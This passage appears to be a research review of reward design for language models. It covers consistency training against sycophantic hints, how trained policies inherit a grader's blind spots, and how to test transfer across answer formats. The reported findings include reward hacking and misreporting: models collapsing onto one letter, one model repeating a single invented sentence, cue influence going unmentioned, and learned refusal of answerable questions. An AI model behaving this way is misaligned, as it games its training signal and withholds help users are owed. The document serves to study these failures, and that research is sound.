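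Developers can look for these failures before training, but the checks require some trusted answers. Elasky and colleagues advise measuring whether the critic is better than the judge on the tasks where the developer plans to use debate. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to choose the expert. If the questions used for these checks have option letters but the real task requires essays, the developer may choose a critic or an expert that works only when the answer is a letter.

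## Training a model to ignore misleading hints, tested on answer letters

Developers also use rewards to change how a model behaves, and the test format matters there too. Suppose a user writes "I believe the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) calls such a hint a cue, meaning text that points to one option without giving valid evidence for it. Models often follow cues to wrong answers, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

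Users are sometimes right, so the intended behaviour is to resist wrong cues and keep using right ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin call training "selective" if it achieves this. The standard is demanding because nothing in the cue shows whether it is right, so the model has to rely on its knowledge of the question. If a model rates Jupiter and Saturn about equally likely, it can reasonably choose Jupiter when a user suggests it and still ignore a suggestion of Mercury.

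Researchers mostly test this with answer letters because letters are easy to score. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reads the model's probabilities for the letters, since scoring free text would require a judge model whose own behaviour would affect the measurement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes free-form questions but reports no sycophancy rate for them, because the wrong answer isn't fixed in advance.

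### Rewarding a rate

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same with and without a cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to give the same response with the cue as it gave without it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations on the prompts with and without the cue. Attention consistency training (AttCT), from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches how each attention head spreads its attention over the text that the two prompts share.

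Copying a whole response has a side effect. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models trained with BCT mentioned the cue less often even when it had changed their answer, which makes the influence harder to detect. Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), rewards only how often the model gives the cued letter. For each question:

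1. The model answers 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it.
2. A program sets $T = 1$ for each answer that gives the cued letter and $T = 0$ for every other answer.
3. The average of $T$ is $p_{\text{cue}}$ for the answers with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for those without it.
4. Each answer written with the cue earns $r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_{\text{cue}})$, and GRPO updates the model.

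If the model gives the cued letter 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer that follows the cue earns $-0.35 \times 0.60 = -0.21$, and any other answer earns $+0.14$. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

The formula doesn't use the answer key. Suppose the cue names the right option and raises the model's accuracy from 30% to 70%. A right answer then gets a reward of −0.12 and a wrong one gets +0.28, which trains the model to ignore a helpful cue.

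Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B with both methods, using an argument for a wrong option as the cue. RMCT used 64 questions, while BCT used 2,048 plus an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples. They then tested the models on much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using that kind of cue and five others. Both methods reduced switching to the cued answer on the trained kind, but BCT reduced it more. On the other five, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only RMCT clearly helped GPT OSS. BCT made GPT OSS more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. RMCT mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained kind less often.

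Imran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions and two models much less capable than the leading ones, and that some switches to the cued option happen by chance. Another limit is that the test was hard. Without a cue, the untrained models were right only 13% and 11% of the time, so a model that resisted a wrong cue was usually still wrong.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin repeated the training with the original settings, the switch rate on the trained cue fell from 65% to about 36%, compared with about 14% in the original team's logs. They scored a lower-precision copy of the trained weights, which may explain part of the difference.

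### Right cues lose their influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions. The cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question, and 239 of the cues were right. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

All four methods made the models follow wrong cues of the kind used in training less often. RMCT had the largest effect, lowering the rate from 49.0% to 9.1% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 4.2% for Llama. To compare right and wrong cues, the team took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training, and suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one.

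The last two columns use questions that the original model answered correctly on its own. They show how much of the model's tendency to follow wrong cues the training removed, depending on where the cue appeared. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Right cue followed, before → after | Wrong cue followed, before → after | Removed, cue before the question | Removed, cue just after the options |
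|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 95.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 92.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 91.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 92.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 72.0 | −15.2 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 92.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 92.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 97.3 | 74.7 |

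Before training, the models followed right cues slightly more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart at least a little. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount, with no gap larger than 7 points.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin point out that a model can satisfy any of the four training objectives by ignoring the cue. The training data often taught this even when the cue was right, because BCT's target is the answer the model gave without the cue, and that answer disagreed with the right cue on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. They tried two versions of BCT whose targets took account of whether the cue was right, but neither made the model selective about which cues to ignore. On Gemma, both versions preserved more of the influence of right cues but removed less of the influence of wrong ones.

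Moving the cue after the options undid most of the benefit of ACT and AttCT, and Llama trained with BCT followed wrong cues more often than it had before training. RMCT on Llama held up best. When the team spread the training cues over four positions, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt. But on Llama, spreading the cues halved BCT's effect on cues at the start, and right cues still lost their influence. All of these prompts asked for a letter, so most of the benefit could disappear even when the answer format stayed the same.

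In the original models, a few attention heads carry the cue to the answer, and the methods also seem to leave this mechanism in place. Resetting those heads in the trained models to the values they take without the cue eliminated 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers eliminated at most 12%.

### When resistance is a preference for D

Gemma's results with RMCT look better than they are. After training, it answered D on 54% of the questions that had no cue. A model that picks D regardless of what the user suggests appears to resist every cue that names another letter.

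Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore shifted the original Gemma's letter frequencies to resemble those of each trained model and repeated the comparison. On the five kinds of cue not used in training, RMCT beat its adjusted Gemma by 18.9 points and BCT beat its own by 16.4, so most of RMCT's apparent lead over BCT disappeared. A stricter count treated every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter. By that count, when a wrong cue came just after the options, RMCT removed only 18% of cue-following, compared with 54% in the table, while BCT removed 36%.

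The reward permits this shortcut. If a model always answers D, a cue for B leaves the rate of B at zero and a cue for D leaves the rate of D at 100%. The rates with and without the cue match, so there is nothing to penalise. At five of the seven learning rates the team tried for Gemma, the model collapsed to nearly the same answer on every question.

Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that keeps the rates without the cue near their starting values. They left it out because they expected those rates to change only if the model's answers without a cue shifted overall, but Gemma's answers did shift in this way. With the extra reward, Gemma showed no strong letter preference, and it followed wrong cues placed just after the options 38% less often by the stricter count.

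### The first token and the written answer

Even reading the answer letter can produce errors. Instead of letting the model write its answer, a researcher can take the letter with the highest probability as the first output token. Gupta, Zhang and Jin started this way, counting tokens such as "B" with and without a space before it. But Llama often writes "(B)", and its tokenizer treats "(B" as one token, which the program didn't count.

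The first-token reading disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of test prompts for the original Llama, 11.6% after ACT and 19.7% after BCT. Because this error grew with training, BCT appeared to make Llama follow the untrained kinds of cue more often. That increase disappeared when the team scored written answers. Grader errors that change with training can similarly create a false gain in free responses.

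Adding the missing tokens did not fully solve the problem for BCT. The program added up the probabilities of all the tokens for each letter, but the model writes the single most probable token, so the letter with the highest total can differ from the letter the model writes. The team eventually scored written answers wherever it could. It checked samples of the remaining first-token readings against written answers and required at least 97% agreement.

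The program also recorded the wrong letter for some written answers. When the prompt contained several worked examples, the models often answered each example before the real question, and the program took the first letter it found. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma's average rate on untrained cues from 59.6% to 54.6%.

### What a reward without letters would have to measure

RMCT's reward has no direct counterpart in free response. With options, a program only has to compare two letters. Without them, the cue becomes a claim such as "I believe Saturn has the shortest day", and a response can assert it, reject it, half accept it or leave it out. In the formula, $T$ can stand for any yes-or-no property of a response, but Imran and colleagues and Gupta, Zhang and Jin used it only for letters. One possible version for free responses, which neither team tested, would work like this:

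1. A researcher removes the options and writes the cue as a claim.
2. The model answers 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it.
3. A language model reads the question, the claim and each response, and decides whether the response asserts the claim as its own answer. It doesn't see whether the prompt contained the cue.
4. The shares of responses that assert the claim replace the two letter rates in the formula.

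Suppose that with the cue, 40% of responses assert that the planet is Saturn, and without it, 2% do. A response that asserts Saturn gets a reward of about −0.23, and every other response gets about +0.15. "Jupiter" gets the higher reward, but so do "Earth" and "Several planets spin very fast". A policy that always answered vaguely, the free-response equivalent of always choosing D, would never assert the claim, so its two rates would match at zero.

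Removing the options also changes the target, $p_{\text{ref}}$. A model guessing among four options picks the cued one about a quarter of the time, but without options it would rarely make one particular wrong claim unprompted. When the cue is wrong, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is therefore often close to zero, and the reward becomes a penalty for agreeing. When the cue is right, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's accuracy without help, so the reward still penalises learning from the user.

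The main grading problem is telling whether a response asserts a claim or only mentions it. For example, "It isn't Saturn" mentions the user's answer but rejects it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images and text, tells its judge to consider the meaning of the whole answer. A "No" that rejects the user's wrong claim and affirms the correct finding does not count as sycophantic, even if the reference answer is "yes".

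Grading mistakes would affect the two prompts unequally, because a model is more likely to mention Saturn when the user has just suggested it. Suppose the cue has no effect and 5% of responses assert Saturn either way. The grader recognises 95% of those. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other responses when the cue is absent and 10% when it is present, because some then mention Saturn to correct the user. The measured rates are 5.7% without the cue and 14.3% with it, and the grader's errors cause the whole gap of almost 9 points. The policy can close the gap by no longer mentioning the user's claim, even to correct it, which is the kind of silence Imran and colleagues designed RMCT to avoid.

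Partial agreement is hard to capture with a yes-or-no measure. A response such as "You may well be right" doesn't quite assert the claim, so it would get the same reward as a correct answer. Imran and colleagues extend their formula to properties with several values by applying it to each value and adding the results. A grader could sort responses into those that assert the claim, those that leave it open and those that do neither. If the shares are 10%, 40% and 50% with the cue and 2%, 8% and 90% without it, the three kinds of response get −0.14, −0.38 and +0.34. Responses that leave the claim open get the largest penalty because the cue increased their share most. But using three categories gives the grader more borderline cases to decide.

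### Sycophancy in open questions and conversations

Other researchers have found that measured sycophancy can rise or fall considerably when the answer options are removed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared lettered and open-ended versions of safety benchmarks on five models. Models gave non-sycophantic answers 19.6 percentage points more often in the open-ended version, though the difference depended heavily on the model. A language model graded the open answers and a fixed rule graded the letters, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

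Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a difference in the other direction for Qwen3-4B. When a user objected to a right answer, the model abandoned it 4.7% of the time when answering with letters and 35.6% in free responses. The questions and the wording of the objections also differed, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

They also measured how much more often a model adopts the user's answer when the objection names one. For Llama-3.1-8B, naming an answer raised the rate by 48.9 points with answer letters and 26.8 points in free responses. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were 14.1 and 15.1 points. The rate rose in both formats for both models, but the increase was similar across formats only for Qwen.

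Instructions about the answer format can also affect how often a model gives in. On multiple-choice questions, Llama gave in 59.5% of the time without such an instruction and 80.1% when the objection also told it to reply with a single letter. Its typical reply was then one character long. When Gupta, Jindal and colleagues moved a request for a concise answer from the objection to the original question in free-response tests, Llama gave in 5.1 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-4B barely changed. A test that removes the options usually changes these instructions as well, so a difference in sycophancy may come from either change.

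Sycophancy in free text is hard to grade. Four annotators labelled 48 responses and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.63. The language-model judge agreed with their majority at 0.70. That is much weaker than the agreement reported for comparing short answers with a reference.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) asks MMLU questions without options and requires a single concise answer, which makes grading easier. It then challenges the model on 1,000 questions that every tested model first answered correctly, and counts how many answers change from right to wrong. The instructions discourage vague replies, but a model that ignores every challenge would get a perfect score.

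In conversation, pressure on a model usually comes after it has answered. The closest cue to this in the experiments of Gupta, Zhang and Jin was a wrong answer planted in an earlier turn. The original Llama stuck to that answer on 75.1% of the questions it could answer correctly on its own. RMCT lowered this to 25.6%, while the other methods left it between 58.0% and 63.8%. This is encouraging for RMCT, but the model still answered with a letter, and nobody argued with it.

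*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 free-form conversations of five turns each. The benchmark records when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. In *SPINE* (2026), the pressure lasts up to 25 turns, and each challenge responds to the model's last reply. A test that puts a single cue in front of a question can't show whether a model would hold its position over that many turns.

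Longer conversations don't necessarily test selectivity. *FIGS* (2026), another conversational benchmark, criticises SYCON Bench for counting every change of position as a failure, because its users never give a valid reason to change. *FIGS* treats holding firm against empty pressure and updating for a good reason as separate requirements. A model trained to ignore users could hold firm but fail to update when it should.

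*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its training rewards. It uses GRPO with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following the evidence in the prompt, and it penalizes flattery and hedging. Unlike rate matching, this method can reward a model for changing its answer when the evidence changes. But a bare hint such as "I believe the answer is Jupiter" contains no evidence, so the reward for following evidence does not train the model to use such a hint when it is correct.

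## What a trained model carries over from its grader

Consistency training was meant to stop models from following wrong hints, but it also made them ignore right ones. A reward can therefore affect more behavior than its designers intended. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this effect in 814 training runs on questions without answer options. A scorer's knowledge of individual answers hardly helped the policy on new questions, but its tendency to reject one kind of question or accept one form of answer did carry over.

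### Rewarding "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the scorer was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a model with GRPO on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open and tested it on about 750 others.

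The runs differed mainly in the scorer:

- An answer key compared each answer with reference strings.
- Five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing a reference.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, judged answers without a reference.
- One of the open judges, Qwen3.5-9B, also judged answers with the reference in its prompt.
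- The policy's own vote rewarded answers that the policy had often given before training.
- Artificial scorers made mistakes that the researchers had placed by hand.

With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, and policies trained on it learned to answer nearly every question. After this training, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training on the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. When the Qwen judge graded Llama, this meant rejecting any answer it rated below 0.98.

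### Knowledge that stays with the scorer

One artificial scorer accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a policy could detect. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of its policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised the accepted mistakes individually. Real judges' mistakes carried over to new questions only slightly more.

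Correct knowledge also carried over poorly. For comparison, Yue and Vance had each untrained policy answer every new question 32 times, then abstain at the trained policy's rate, choosing the questions where its answers agreed least. The table shows the difference in "true reward" (the training reward recalculated with trusted grades and scaled to 100) and the answers that changed.

| Scorer in training | True reward minus the voting rule's | Wrong answers turned right, per 100 | Right answers turned wrong, per 100 |
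|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sonnet | +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen judge with the reference | +1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Policy's own vote | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The policy's own vote contains no outside knowledge, so its row shows how much the answers change from training alone. The three better-informed scorers added a net 0.4 to 1.2 more correct answers per hundred new questions than that vote did. Training still saved computing time, because the trained policy did about as well with one answer as it had before training with a vote over 32 answers.

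This makes sense for trivia, where learning one capital doesn't help a model learn another. The training setup also matters. Without GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, 22% to 94% of answers to new questions changed. Two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy.

Developers can instead keep the scorer in use after training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which answers to show. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. But they had trained the selector on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it beat the filter and still scored worse than never answering, so keeping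 the scorer doesn't guarantee that it will work on another set of questions.

### Twelve answers and a lost category

Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. They wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 present-day questions correctly. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state questions it had answered correctly before, and to 1% of the present-day questions.

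The training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below its threshold. The three other judges tested this way had similar effects at their strictest settings.

Strictness alone explains part of this. When an answer key with random rejections made the policies abstain equally often, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen refused 19%. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions, changed only the verdicts on those twelve, and trained again. The strict scorer used the Mistral judge's rejections at its 35% setting, and the lenient one used the Qwen judge's rejections at a setting where it accepted as many answers as the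 answer key did. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy later refused.

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama, strict scorer (%) | Qwen, strict scorer (%) | Llama, lenient scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 | – |
| 8 | 91 | 81 | – |
| 12 | 97 | 76 | 90 |

This is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the loss. Each cell had only two or three runs, and their results varied, but the gap between rejecting none of the twelve answers and rejecting all of them is large in every column. With the lenient scorer, the three runs refused 0%, 1% and 13% when the scorer accepted all twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% when it rejected them.

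The policies also exaggerated the judges' tendencies. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers on former-state capitals and 46% of those on present-day capitals. After training on that judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. At the lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the correct former-state answers, and Llama refused 7% of those questions. A judge's error rate for a category therefore doesn't directly predict how much of that category the policy will refuse.

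After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama answered "I don't know" when asked for the capitals of some former states. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing that, it still gave the right capital for 94% of those states. An ordinary multiple-choice test would probably miss these refusals, because it also makes the model give an answer.

### Why the usual numbers missed it

Accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the missing category because the judges changed which questions the policies refused more than how many. At the strictest setting, policies trained on judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after training with random rejections.

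A model's average reward barely drops even if it refuses every question it could answer in a small category. Of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions, Llama could correctly answer 11 about the capitals of former states. Refusing all 11 would lose 50 points on each, on the 100-point scale, but would lower the average true reward by only about 0.7.

Adding more judges didn't help, because they rejected many of the same correct answers. A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness led Llama to refuse 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen to refuse 85%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise warns that using a group of judges reduces the biases of individual members but not those they share.

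The problem also affected questions that ask which country a place is in. Yue and Vance suspected this from the training verdicts and five test examples, then checked 2,569 new questions. Llama policies trained on strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained on the answer key refused 3%.

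An answer key can also cause refusals. On NQ-open, exact matching against the reference strings rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that an audit by Sonnet counted as right. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions, so the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to every question.

### The spread of longer answers and favoured positions

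Yue and Vance compared scorer errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A value of 1 means the effect carried over completely.

| Scorer error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by a hidden formula | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects the same right answers as a judge | 0.26 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
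| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The effect carried over more when the pattern was easier for a policy to recognise in a new question or in its own answer. In the test of long answers, the scorer accepted 80% of wrong answers that had at least five words, and all eight policies wrote longer answers to new questions.

A change in the form of a model's answers can be useful. After training with the OLMo judge at its default threshold, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, and its answers roughly doubled in length. Among the questions it still answered, it corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes, compared with 12% after training on the answer key. Yue and Vance read 14 of the corrected answers and found that most were real corrections, though Sonnet had graded a few generously.

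What a model learns from its grader can also be useless. In one run without the drift penalty, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) found a related effect with answer options. Several models learned to favour option A while training on mathematics and kept doing so on questions from other subjects. On one prompt, the most affected model chose a harmful option on 84% of attempts when it was in position A and never when it was in position B, which showed that the model was responding to the option's position rather than its content on that prompt.

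### Rewarding a policy's own majority answer

Since so little of the grader's knowledge carried over, Yue and Vance tried a scorer with no knowledge of its own. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Across both policies and all three question sets, training this way scored 0.2 points below training on the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The trained models also still answered most questions about the capitals of former states. Llama refused 11% of them and Qwen refused 9%.

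Yue and Vance conclude that a scorer needs no knowledge of its own, which is too strong as a general claim. The average includes NQ-open, where the answer key was unreliable and the model's own vote beat it by 2.6 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. On the other two sets, the model's own vote was 0.2 to 3.4 points worse than the key, averaging about 1.2. Training with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the model's own vote, and training with the judge that saw the references scored 3.1 higher. The model's own vote is still attractive for developers who have neither a strong judge nor an answer key, especially when missing whole categories would be a serious problem.

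The method still needs some labels. The 3.4-point shortfall came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the majority answer was right only 47% of the time, so the reward led it to answer too often. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed the problem, but developers need a sample of questions with known answers to find the right threshold.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

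Training on mathematics could produce gains that carry over more widely, because a method for solving equations, unlike the name of a capital, applies to many questions. *Where and What to Reward?* tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without post-training, on 5,000 prompts at a time, using the same training algorithm each time.

The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier with reference answers or a reward model trained on preference data. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 use a language model to judge the quality of open-ended responses, and HumanEval tests code. All scores are percentages.

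| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
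| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a reward model nearly matched RLVR on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. RLVR did slightly better on the hardest problems, which came from AIME. Better formatting can't explain much of the improvement on MATH-500, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% in both runs.

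Much of this mathematical ability may have been present before training. Given 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 33.3% of AIME problems at least once, compared with 36.7% for the chat-trained model and 38.9% for the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. Ability that was already present would help explain why such different prompts had similar effects.

Open-ended quality depended much more on the training. Training with the verifier on mathematics prompts raised AlpacaEval from 4.3% to 29.9%, but the starting model had never learned to hold a conversation. Before this training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterward, so some of the gain probably came from learning to finish a response. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had post-training, the same verifier training raised AlpacaEval only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while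 chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1%.

*Where and What to Reward?* concludes that open-ended gains require a reward model, but the prompts mattered at least as much. With Qwen on mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics to chat prompts added another 26.9. The chat prompts have no reference answers, so the experiment couldn't pair them with a verifier and can't completely separate the two factors.

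The size of the chat-trained model's lead on open-ended requests depends on the judge. It beat the model trained on mathematics with a verifier by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval with the main judge, but by 13.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both judges ranked the policies in the same order. The chat-trained model wrote longer responses to open-ended requests, but its mathematics solutions stayed about as long as before. Its lead on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and layout.

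### From written answers to option letters

Rewards for free responses can also improve multiple-choice scores. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions drawn from scientific and technical documents. For each question, a judge received the source passage and a rubric with 5 to 10 weighted criteria, while the policy received only the question. GRPO compared 32 answers at a time.

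The policy's average rubric score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The same judge graded training and testing, so this gain may include habits that appeal to that judge. The other tests used known answers:

| Benchmark | Answer format | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Free response, final answer checked | 84.53 | 85.44 | +0.91 |
| MATH | Free response, final answer checked | 50.06 | 52.88 | +2.82 |
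| GPQA Main | Option letter | 25.22 | 33.93 | +8.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Option letter | 24.24 | 32.32 | +8.08 |

Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that GPQA improved most because its science questions resemble the training material. But the starting model did no better on GPQA than random guessing, which gives 25% with four options. It may have lacked the knowledge or failed to turn what it knew into a readable choice. The team also trained only one policy, and the two GPQA gains aren't independent because GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main.

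Answer format could have a large effect on scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 10.1% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and four kinds of training raised its score to between 15.2% and 20.2%. A model that reliably gave a valid letter would be unlikely to score so low. Scores on such a small benchmark are also unstable, and two runs of the same recipe in that study differed by 4 points.

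Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced some of these problems in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They compared policies trained with different rewards, shuffled the options, averaged ten test runs and used GPT-4o to read answers that a program couldn't extract. On GPQA-Diamond, training with rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over training with a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. They had chosen training prompts to match GPQA's subjects, so the test differed from training mainly in format. Together with the smaller gain from Xie and colleagues' rubric probe, this suggests that training on written answers can help with option letters, but it doesn't establish that training on option letters will help with written answers.

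### Results by kind of question and form of answer

A policy's results should be broken down by kind of question, because an average can hide a category that the policy has stopped answering. Yue and Vance recommend starting before training, with a check that requires no answer key. The untrained policy answers each question 32 times, the judge scores each answer given at least 31 times, and the researcher counts the rejections in each category. On the training questions, the strict judges rejected 75% of these consistent answers about former states, compared with 46% across all categories for Llama and 39% for Qwen.

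Broad categories can still hide the problem. The judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident, correct answers to training questions about capitals, the lowest rate for any kind of question. This was because most of those questions were about familiar countries. The trained policies refused 87% of fresh questions, which were mostly about little-known places and former states. A researcher has to separate familiar from unfamiliar cases and write extra questions for small groups. Also testing each group with refusals blocked would show whether the policy lost the answers or only stopped giving them.

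Evaluations should also report separate scores for option letters, short answers and long responses, along with refusal rates and answer lengths, because the gap between two policies can depend on the form of answer. The policy trained on mathematics with a verifier and the one trained on chat differed by 0.6 points on MATH-500 but by more than 31 on AlpacaEval.

Researchers don't know how far blind spots like the one for former states extend to larger models or longer tasks. The effect was weaker in models smaller than the two main policies, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a frontier model. Yue and Vance also tried to extend the experiment to open-ended requests that a model could answer or refuse. Before training, they checked two judges' verdicts on 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The judges' rejections didn't concentrate in any category, so there was no blind spot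 for a policy to learn, and Yue and Vance didn't train a policy.

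## How to design a transfer test and read its result

Comparing two formats, as the audio experiment did, can show that a gain depends on the answer options, but not how the policy uses them. A developer can learn more by testing the policy in a series of formats, each removing another way to score well without the intended behaviour. If the gain disappears at one step, the shortcut removed there is the first explanation to check.

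### Seven held-out formats

| Format | Shortcut it removes | Shortcut it leaves | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Options in a new order, and more or fewer of them | Favouring a letter or position | Eliminating weak distractors | Compare the letter with the key |
| 2. One pool of options for several questions | Comparing only the few options written for one question | Recognising an answer the policy could not produce | Compare each letter with the key |
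| 3. The same pool with some right answers deleted | Picking the least implausible option because one must be right | Answering "none" too often | "None" is right where the answer is missing and wrong elsewhere |
| 4. Short free response | Using a list of candidates | Naming several candidates, or using wording the grader favours | Answer matching by an audit grader, with a sample checked by people |
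| 5. Long explanation | Giving a right answer with wrong or missing reasoning | Length, confident style, mentioning everything | A rubric, plus a check of whether the claims are true |
| 6. Structured output or code | Persuasive prose | Valid form with wrong contents, or code that passes only the visible tests | Check the form, then the values; run hidden test cases |
| 7. Several turns, or tools | Answering in one go without looking anything up or adapting | Habits tied to the tools or conversations used in training | Check the final result and the record of actions |

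Later formats also demand more skill. A policy that can identify why Jupiter's day is short may still explain it badly. The researcher therefore has to run every test on the untrained model too, and compare gains instead of scores. The first four formats can use the same questions, except those that make no sense without options. Each format needs a new conversation so that the options shown in one format aren't visible in the next. The last three formats usually need different questions, so a smaller gain there is harder to interpret.

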